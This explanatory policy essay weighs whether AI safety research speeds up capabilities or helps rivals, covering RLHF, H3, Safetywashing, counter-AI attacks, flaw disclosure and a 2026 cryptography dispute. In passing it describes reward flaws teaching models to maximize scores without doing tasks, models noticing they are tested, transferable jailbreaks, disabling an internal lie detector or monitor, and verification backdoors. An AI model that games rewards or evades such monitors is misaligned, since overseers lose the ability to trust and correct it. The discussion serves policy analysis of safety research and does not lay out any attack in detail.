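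The result, InstructGPT, was safer in some ways. On tasks where answers should contain only information from the prompt, it made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased. It was also a much better product. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

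The comparison measured which answers people preferred, not how much the small and large models knew. It used requests from OpenAI's customers, nearly half of which asked the model to write something. RLHF at first made performance worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they avoided most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. Good prompting could also produce part of the gain in preference. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

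RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. That is still worth a lot to a competitor, and it was cheap. OpenAI used 40 contractors and three sets of prompts, the largest with 33,000. This cost far less than training a model a hundred times bigger.

### From induction heads to a new architecture

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. In 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described parts of transformers, called induction heads, that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy the word that came after it. They argued that this sort of recall accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

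Attention needs a lot of computation for long texts because the amount grows with the square of the text's length. An alternative design, the state space model, avoids this problem but was worse at predicting text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why. They had small models read a string of 30 symbols and recall the one that had followed a special marker. A model with attention was always right. Two existing state space models were right 36 and 7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 5 percent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing distant words. They designed a new layer, H3, that could do both, and it solved the exercise perfectly.

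H3 also predicted real text better than the two older state space models. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, the older two scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6, and hybrids of this kind generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

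A team that included Fu and Dao followed this with another architecture, Hyena, in 2023. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the paper on induction heads. RAND warns that efficient designs inspired by interpretability are no safer than older ones but help developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

Interpretability was only one ingredient, however. Fu and colleagues also drew on an older idea for reducing the compute that attention requires. When they added two attention layers to an older state space model, it scored 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, which required no knowledge of induction heads.

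A government reviewer would have had trouble predicting this. The research on induction heads explained how existing models work, but not how to build a better one, which other people, most of them at Stanford, worked out later. A rule that restricted every finding with this kind of potential would have to cover nearly all interpretability research, although RAND knows of only "a few cases" in which such research led to new architectures.

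### Training on the test

A test for a dangerous ability usually consists of tasks and a way to score the results, and reinforcement learning needs the same two things. Suppose a model is tested on breaking into 200 practice servers, and a program checks whether it succeeded. A developer could run the exercise thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked, which would make the model better at hacking. Such a test may also reveal methods of attack, which is a separate danger.

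RAND mentions this possibility for cyber evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer trying to build a dangerous ability could use the test just to measure its progress. Neither source gives an example of either use, but this is only mildly reassuring because a developer who had done it would be unlikely to disclose it.

A less worrying version has certainly happened. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions created for safety experiments in which people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. AI companies now quote their GPQA scores to show how good their models are at science. A hard test attracts effort to raise the score, which Bucknall and colleagues call "benchmark-chasing". They point out that this can be useful when the test measures safety.

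Evaluators also develop ways to maximize a model's performance, because a test that underestimates a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is. One such technique is to tell the model to "think step by step". Bucknall and colleagues note that this greatly improved performance on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now have the instruction built into their standing prompt. The technique didn't originate in safety research, so it isn't an example of spillover. But anyone who invents a better one for an evaluation will also have found a way to improve any model's performance.

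### "Safetywashing" and the capabilities score

These cases show that spillover happens but not how common it is. The best-known attempt to quantify the connection between safety and capability is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

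They took 26 chat models and collected their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as math problems and exam questions. They put the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that all had the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, called PC₁. It captured about 71 percent of all the variation between the models, so one number summarizes a model's general ability fairly well:

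capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

They also scored the same models on each safety benchmark, always counting a higher number as safer, and calculated

capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation, across models, of capabilities score and safety score.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100 percent if models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and −100 percent if the order is exactly reversed. Ren and colleagues call anything under 40 percent low. The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capability looks much like another capability test.

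| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 33.2% |
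| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. It was hard to guess in advance which ones would, and sometimes the result depended on how researchers calculated the score. Calibration is one example. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when the model gets more answers right. Another measure, which isolates the calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

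But Ren and colleagues measured how capability affects safety scores, while spillover is the effect of safety research on capability. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but it doesn't follow that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. The study leaves out interpretability, which inspired H3, because the field had no established benchmarks. The models are from 2024 or earlier. The "alignment" benchmarks measured whether people like a model's answers, which is weak evidence of whether it would deceive or sabotage its developer.

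The study is more useful for deciding what counts as safety research. If a developer can raise a safety score just by using more computing power, a higher score doesn't prove that a project is safety research. Ren and colleagues also complain that people tend to classify a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) ran into the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define capability work for a proposed limit on AI companies' computing power. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify each activity by its real effect. They propose counting some harmless work as capability work to avoid missing work that speeds up AI. Officials who applied this rule to an exemption for safety research would write a narrow one.

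### Newer models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides more recent figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which discusses how developers could agree on limits to AI progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the article, reports the results of automated audits of four models for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better. The scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Like the correlations in *Safetywashing*, this evidence concerns the effect of capability on safety.

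To measure directly how much a safety method improves capabilities, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it and compare how well the two perform, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Without such comparisons for today's methods, the best guide is how each kind of safety research affects a model.

Alignment training still seems the most likely to improve performance. Kaplan says models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning, the same stage at which they learn to be honest and harmless. Anthropic runs thousands of automated exercises at this stage, according to 凤凰网, and a flaw in how even one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize its score without doing the task. A method for finding such flaws would make models safer, but it would also make them better at doing what customers want.

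Monitoring usually doesn't change the model, so a rival would gain little from it except safety. It can even make a product worse, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did by blocking more harmless requests. Many monitors also rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, and OpenAI has found that better models can do more tasks without writing anything down. A developer that insisted on readable reasoning might therefore have to give up some performance.

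Interpretability research on a finished model doesn't change the model either. Any capability gains come from other people using ideas from the research, as with H3, so these gains may be rare but occasionally large.

Safety work also takes time and computing power that a company could have used to improve capabilities. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to concentrate on security and alignment research. A rival that received the findings without doing the research wouldn't face that delay.

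### The value of a training insight

Kaplan's article also says that in recent years algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips, has dominated the growth in what models can do. That claim makes spillover more important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the computing power a developer needs to reach the same level of ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.

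US export controls mainly restrict chips, but an insight that gets 10 percent more out of every chip gives a developer with 100,000 chips the equivalent of 10,000 more, and customs checks can't stop an insight from crossing the border. If methods matter as much as Kaplan believes, a paper that reveals a good one can partly offset the chip controls, even if its authors were only interested in safety.

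Lower computing needs may also weaken a possible safeguard. Some proposals for international agreements would let researchers publish algorithms freely, because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous comment on LessWrong, points out that this works less well if a frontier model no longer needs an enormous cluster. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

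There are other reasons not to read too much into Kaplan's claim. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 notes in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms its models use or how much each one contributes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the progress came from safety research. And Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments use so much of it.

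Much of the progress may also have come from better training data, which has little to do with safety papers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public model designs and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han used far less computing power than a frontier developer does, so the proportions could differ for large models. If they are similar, a rival would gain more from learning how a company selects its training data than from most ideas that interpretability could inspire.

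AI companies behave as if such insights were valuable. The independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is a safety question because AI could advance faster than people can oversee it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions kept training secrets out of a safety report, but they also left readers unable to check much of it.

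In November, OpenAI published figures going back several years on how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The figures show OpenAI's progress but not the methods behind it, so they help a competitor much less than a training method would.

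### Insights that a rival has or will soon find

Spillover into capabilities doesn't matter if the rival already has the insight, and with published work the spillover has already happened. RLHF was valuable knowledge in early 2022. Today every major developer uses some form of it, so another paper explaining the basics would give a Chinese company nothing new. The same is true of H3, which has been public since December 2022.

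A rough formula estimates how much time a rival would gain from the leak of an unpublished insight. If better methods let followers match an existing ability with *r* times less computing power each year, and the leaked insight reduces the computing power they need by a further factor of *g*, the leak moves them forward by about ln *g* / ln *r* years. For an insight that halves the computing power needed (*g* = 2), the gain is seven or eight months if *r* is 3 and two months if *r* is 60.

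The higher figure comes from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on LessWrong. One commenter objected that followers look so fast partly because some of the models they caught up with, such as Grok 3, had used computing power inefficiently. Catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini is harder, and the commenter expected the estimate to match earlier research again without the inefficient models. Followers therefore probably catch up more slowly with the companies whose secrets are most worth protecting.

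How easily rivals can rediscover an insight also depends on how much computing power it took to find. Several people may think of the same clever change to a reward formula in the same month. But if a company learned which of 50 training recipes works by trying them all at large scale, a rival with fewer chips can't easily repeat the search. Chip controls keep this second kind of secret useful for longer, but a safety paper can reveal it in one sentence about how the model was trained.

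### The frontier and the gap

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two fears about spillover from safety research: that it may advance the world's most capable AI, and that it may help a rival catch up with the leader. A paper can do one without the other, depending on who already knew its contents.

Suppose an American developer has 10 units of effective computing power (its chips multiplied by how well it uses them) and a Chinese developer has 5. An American safety paper then reveals a trick that gives any developer not already using it 20 percent more effective computing power.

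| Who used the trick before | American developer | Chinese developer | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 → 12 | 5 → 6 | 2.0 → 2.0 times |
| Only the American | 10 → 10 | 5 → 6 | 2.0 → 1.7 times |
| Both | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 | 2.0 → 2.0 times |

If the trick is new to everyone, AI as a whole advances by 20 percent and the proportional American lead stays the same. That should trouble people who think AI is already moving too fast, but not those who mainly want to stay ahead of China. If the trick was an American company's secret, the most advanced AI gets no better, but the American lead shrinks.

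Sometimes, though, a developer's absolute level of capability matters more than the size of the lead. If 6 units were enough to build a model that can design a dangerous pathogen, the Chinese developer would reach that point in both of the first two cases. The example also assumes that both developers benefit equally. A design that saves memory may help the developer with worse chips more, while a technique that only helps in very large training runs favors the developer with more chips.

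Restricting sharing with China can protect an American company's secret, as in the second case. It does much less to stop a technique that is new to everyone from improving the most advanced AI, because American developers would still use it.

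## Do findings about AI weaknesses help a rival attack?

A safety finding can help a rival even if it doesn't improve the rival's own AI. If a paper explains how an AI system fails, readers can use it to repair such systems or to make them fail on purpose. Military researchers use the term "counter-AI" for making an opponent's AI systems fail, leak information or misbehave.

Whether publication favors the attacker depends largely on whether anyone can fix the flaw, and how soon. Programmers can fix most software bugs within weeks, but some weaknesses of AI models have no known fix.

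### Attacking an opponent's AI

NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a catalog of attacks on AI called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to stop a system from working, make it give wrong answers, extract private information, or get it to do something its developer forbids, which is the aim of a jailbreak. The catalog also separates attackers who know a system's inner workings from those who can only send it inputs and watch what happens.

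Which safety research helps an attacker depends on the attacker's access to the model. Anyone with an account can try a published jailbreak on a public chatbot, but interpretability results are most useful to someone who has the model's weights. For instance, a paper on an internal lie detector helps the developer who installs the detector, but it also helps a thief who has a copy of the weights and wants to stop the detector from flagging lies. Robustness research also helps both defenders and attackers, because researchers testing whether camouflage can fool an image recognition system have to look for camouflage that does.

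An enemy can't access most military systems until a war starts, so it can't test attacks on them in advance. But armed forces sometimes build on existing models. In 2024, researchers at China's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot based on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released. Published research on Llama's weaknesses therefore also points to possible weaknesses in that chatbot.

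The US and Chinese militaries are both interested in AI weaknesses. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications, set up an AI Security Center to find and counter weaknesses in AI systems. The NSA website now lists a Super Intelligence Security Center, which is probably the same body under the current administration's preferred name for AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for work on defenses against deceptive inputs through its GARD program. A later program, SABER, is meant to give the military a team that attacks its own battlefield AI to find weaknesses. Chinese military writers have discussed corrupting an opponent's data and deceiving its algorithms. Their articles are evidence of interest, but they don't show that China can do either.

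GARD's researchers put their testing tools on the internet for anyone to use. The Pentagon evidently thought that these general tools would help American developers more than foreign attackers. That reasoning would not apply to disclosing a flaw in a particular American weapon.

It also matters whose systems have the flaw. If only American systems have it, telling China exposes them without making Chinese systems safer. If only Chinese systems have it, the United States gives up a possible weapon by warning China. The warning might still be in the American interest, since a flaw that lets an enemy fool an early-warning system may also cause the system to raise a false alarm on its own. Flaws shared by both countries' systems are the hardest to decide about, because each side would like to repair its own systems and leave the other's unrepaired.

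### When publication helps the defender

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing dangerous knowledge prevents more harm than it causes. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have found the same thing anyway or heard it from other attackers, or if using it takes rare skills or expensive equipment. But some defensive knowledge is easy to use for attack, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid detection.

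Defenders benefit if a paper tells them something new and more people start working on a solution. But a good solution has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it, with trade-offs they will accept.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that range depends on what researchers publish. Code mostly helps amateurs, since experts can write their own, while an original insight can help even experts. Leaving the code out of a paper may therefore stop a petty criminal, but it will hardly slow the Chinese government, since China has some of the world's best AI laboratories. To keep a flaw from such a state, researchers would have to withhold the idea itself, and the state might still find the flaw on its own.

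Openness works well for software bugs because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also find many bugs by themselves. Openness works less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. Openness works worst for nuclear engineering, because plans for a centrifuge that enriches uranium don't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

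An invented example shows how much the harm depends on the repair. Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own after six months, and that they do one unit of harm for each month they know about it and it remains unfixed. The table gives the total harm over two years.

| How long a repair takes | Publish at once | Tell only the developer until the repair is ready | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
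| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 12 months with outside help, 20 without | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| More than two years | 24 | 18 | 18 |

For a bug that takes a month to repair, private notice is clearly best. In the second case, publication lets attackers start six months earlier, but outside researchers shorten the repair by eight months, so publication is slightly better. If they shortened it by only four months, publication would be worse. In the last case, the only effect of publication is six more months of attacks. The example assumes that attackers can use the flaw immediately and that the developer won't hear of it in some other way.

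Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit human habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop employees from trusting a voice they know. This argument concerns people who use AI as a weapon, whereas in counter-AI the AI system is the target. A developer can change a model more easily than a society can change its habits, so the conclusion about publishing doesn't automatically apply to flaws in models, though the same factors matter.

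### Flaws in AI models

Safeguards around a model are the easiest part to repair. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter and protect all users at once. Anthropic took less than three weeks to deploy a new filter against the jailbreak behind the June 2026 directive. Such a filter is a less complete fix than a software patch, because it may miss a variation on the technique it was trained to stop.

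Weaknesses in the trained model itself are harder to fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an AI system misread it, and attackers have defeated many of the proposed defenses. Language models may similarly mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction from the user. Developers have made both failures rarer, but nobody knows how to rule them out. NIST's catalog of attacks (2025) also covers the limits of some existing defenses.

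Learning about a flaw can help users protect themselves even when nobody can fix it. An air force that learns how easily its image recognition can be fooled might require confirmation from radar before anyone fires, and a bank might stop letting a model that reads customers' emails also move their money. But users have to hear about the flaw and care enough to accept the drawbacks of these precautions, so publication protects careful users much better than careless ones.

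Repairs also have to reach every copy of the model. A company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can release a better version, but some users will keep the old one, and an attacker can choose the old one because it lacks the repair. Repairs to a model inside thousands of drones or missiles may have to wait for maintenance.

Many attacks carry over from one model to another, and Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a standard way to attack a system whose workings are hidden. GCG, the automatic jailbreak method behind one of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, builds its attacks on models with public weights, and some of those attacks also worked on commercial chatbots. When a flaw affects many models, more developers need the warning and attackers have more targets. Carryover is also one of the few ways a public paper could help an enemy attack a secret military system.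 But the enemy could not be sure the attack would work until it tried, so relying on it in a war plan would be risky.

Attackers would probably have found many chatbot jailbreaks anyway, because so many people look for them. They are much less likely to discover a blind spot in a monitor that a company uses only internally. In the earlier example of the American researcher's draft, the short phrase that disables the monitor would be new to almost everyone, and honest readers would lose little if it were cut from the paper.

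Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument, because if every team reasons that way, all of them publish, even when everyone would be better off if they all waited. They suggest that each team choose the rule it would want the whole field to follow.

### Who hears about a flaw first

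In computer security, the person who finds a bug usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a delay, often of about a month. OpenAI adopted a similar practice in 2019 when it temporarily held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, which it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show how easy it was. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months rather than one. A more basic difference is that a software maker uses the delay to fix the bug, while nobody could make a similar fix to protect the public from fake text.

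Besides publishing work immediately or delaying publication, researchers can share it only with selected people. A University of Washington team did this with Grover, a model that writes fake news and can help detect it. For several months, researchers had to email the team to get the larger versions, which the team later released to everyone. Restricted sharing lets some outsiders check the work and look for defenses, but its success depends heavily on who receives the work, and a list of trusted colleagues may leave out the person who would have solved the problem.

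AI companies now use all three. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse. Competitors can evidently test each other's products for flaws and publish the results, at least when both are in the same country. The same year, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large American AI companies, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other. Anthropic's program for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks is a form of private notice.

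No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. An American who finds a flaw in a Chinese model can write to its developer, subject to Entity List restrictions, but the details could then reach the Chinese government under China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities. This matters little unless American models share the flaw.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The closest current case involves weaknesses that AI models found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, rather than weaknesses in the models themselves. But the American government and the AI companies have had to decide who may know about a flaw before people can fix it, and whether anyone should keep looking for more.

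In July 2026, Anthropic openly published its first findings of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a better attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this, because the world was choosing new algorithms. By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, publishing was an easy decision, because an algorithm that nobody has deployed takes little effort to drop.

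Later findings did affect cryptography in use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they haven't broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Three days before the statement, the NSA and two other agencies had announced that the discoveries were no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. That encryption, called post-quantum cryptography because it should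 also withstand quantum computers, doesn't share the weaknesses.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography because the NSA asked them to (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei considers it unclear whether all three did, and the companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The sources said the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. It is not known whether these measures would be binding or who would enforce them.

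Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, which is one reason for the caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted that the government should decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when".

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that researchers must be careful about revealing attacks on systems in use, especially while others need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without that financial interest would make the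 same argument.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view, because a third could probably do the same. But both have unusually strong models, so secrecy could still delay an attacker by some months. Others could use that time to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, as Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

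One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for codebreaking and Chinese laboratories keep working, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. It also stops American companies from looking for flaws in the new encryption while everyone is hurrying to adopt it, which may be the worst part for defenders. Keeping known attacks secret doesn't require anyone to stop testing the new encryption.

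Secrecy has also been incomplete. The security expert Christopher Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the government hasn't named the affected algorithms and that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Outsiders have been guessing which algorithms are affected from NSA guidance that tells operators what to remove. A foreign intelligence service can make the same guess, while an ordinary company may not know which of its systems to replace first. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could cause outages. The announcement also caused the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, to fall steeply, though it prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

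AI developers would face a similar problem if they found a dangerous flaw in their models. Any useful warning would show attackers roughly where to look, and a warning too vague to help attackers may also be too vague to help users. But cryptographers already have a replacement, so they can end the secrecy once most systems have switched to it. A model weakness with no known fix has no such end point. Keeping it secret makes sense only if somebody is working on a defense in the meantime, and that work will probably take longer the more people the secrecy excludes.

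American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and the proposed clearances would exclude many of them. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work. A similar rule for AI weaknesses would keep foreign safety researchers from helping to fix them, much as the June directive briefly did.

Another question is who should decide whether to disclose a weakness. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it knows about, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks. He also wonders whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and was exploiting them, but only people with access to classified information can answer that. Even if the NSA wasn't exploiting them, an agency that breaks codes has a reason to leave flaws unfixed, and an agency that wants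 to defeat foreign AI would have the same reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that works on everybody's models.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do. Such testing is a form of evaluation, so a blanket exemption for evaluations would have lifted export restrictions on sending a laboratory in China the results, including the methods that the companies now refuse to publish.

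## Which kinds of safety research are least risky to share?

A standard form for reporting AI accidents is safe to share with a rival, unlike a method for breaking encryption. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical AI safety on four risks to see where rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate with the least danger.

- Cooperation may advance the global frontier, meaning that the world's most capable AI becomes more capable. A state that wanted the gain for itself would object to this, and so would anyone who thinks no country should have it.
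- It may help the rival catch up, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources that the rival receives in order to take part.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate how well AI could attack a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know a lot about those networks.
- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor or misusing shared computers.

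Their ratings are judgments, with no formula behind them.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
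| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

None of the ratings is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. But they think verification and protocols are easier, because partners can limit sharing to what both sides already know. This is harder with infrastructure, which has many uses, and with evaluations, which are meant to find out something new.

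The last column matters mostly for joint projects. A government that only wanted to let researchers publish or send their findings could almost ignore it. Without that column, infrastructure and evaluations have the same ratings.

### Verification

Research on verification rarely makes anyone's AI better, because verification mostly checks existing claims. The two sides can also decide in advance what an inspector will learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may also inspect the aircraft before it takes off, or supply its own.

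One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. It could uncover properties that the system's developers didn't know about, and some of these might help them improve the system. Bucknall and colleagues think partners can avoid such topics.

The risk to other secrets is harder to avoid. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips may also see its security measures. Making a device that reports what a chip is doing can require detailed knowledge of the chip, which a government may want to keep from a rival. Some proposed devices would partly avoid this problem by working with any chip design.

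Jointly built tools could also contain what Bucknall and colleagues call "verification backdoors". Suppose American and Chinese engineers write the software that reports how much computing power each country's data centers use. If one side hid a flaw in it, that side could later train a forbidden model while its reports looked normal. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools as open source and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. Secrecy rules would interfere with this, because outsiders couldn't read the code to check it for backdoors.

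Rivals have a better reason to cooperate on verification than on most safety research, because a method for checking an agreement is worth little unless both sides trust it, whereas a country can benefit from an evaluation that nobody else uses. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that every country gains if all adopt the same verification technology, and that pooling experts could speed up the work. The experts it mentions are in Britain, the United States and France, so its argument for pooling them applies most directly to allies. Its case for cooperation between rivals relies on nuclear precedents such as the joint measurement of explosions in 1988.

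### Protocols

Protocols include shared procedures, such as company safety frameworks, and scientific reviews, such as the International AI Safety Report, to which both American and Chinese experts contributed. All four risks are minimal because this work mostly records existing knowledge.

Sharing some protocols takes more care. For example, a standard for protecting model weights from theft could reveal weaknesses in existing security systems, so Bucknall and colleagues would share only general standards and keep each organization's own measures confidential.

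With technical standards, politics may be a bigger problem than leaked secrets. Governments and companies often promote standards that favor their own products, and World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organizations have pushed favorable standards through the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, and can then impose them on foreign companies in China. They consider this kind of misuse the exception. It would also harm trade more than security.

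### Infrastructure and evaluations

Infrastructure means the equipment and software that people use for safety research, apart from the AI systems themselves. Its ratings cover very different things. A computing cluster shared by several countries is at one extreme. A partner could use it to train a more capable model or develop a weapon. The partner would find this harder to hide on shared machines than at home, but might still gain something before anyone noticed.

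Software for running tests is at the other extreme. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from a foundation in Singapore, are general tools that reveal no national secrets. Government safety institutes from several countries used both in a joint testing exercise in 2024. An exemption for "infrastructure" would cover both this software and the cluster, although only the cluster poses much risk.

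The risk of sharing evaluations varies just as much. One danger is that a test helps to improve the model, which accounts for the ratings in the first two columns. A test of biological or cyber abilities can also reveal expert knowledge about weapons, unlike a test of whether a model gives false or biased answers. Research on the reliability of tests, such as ways to tell whether a model has already seen the questions in training, is also fairly safe to share. Rivals even have complementary skills here, because testing a model in many languages takes people who know those languages and cultures.

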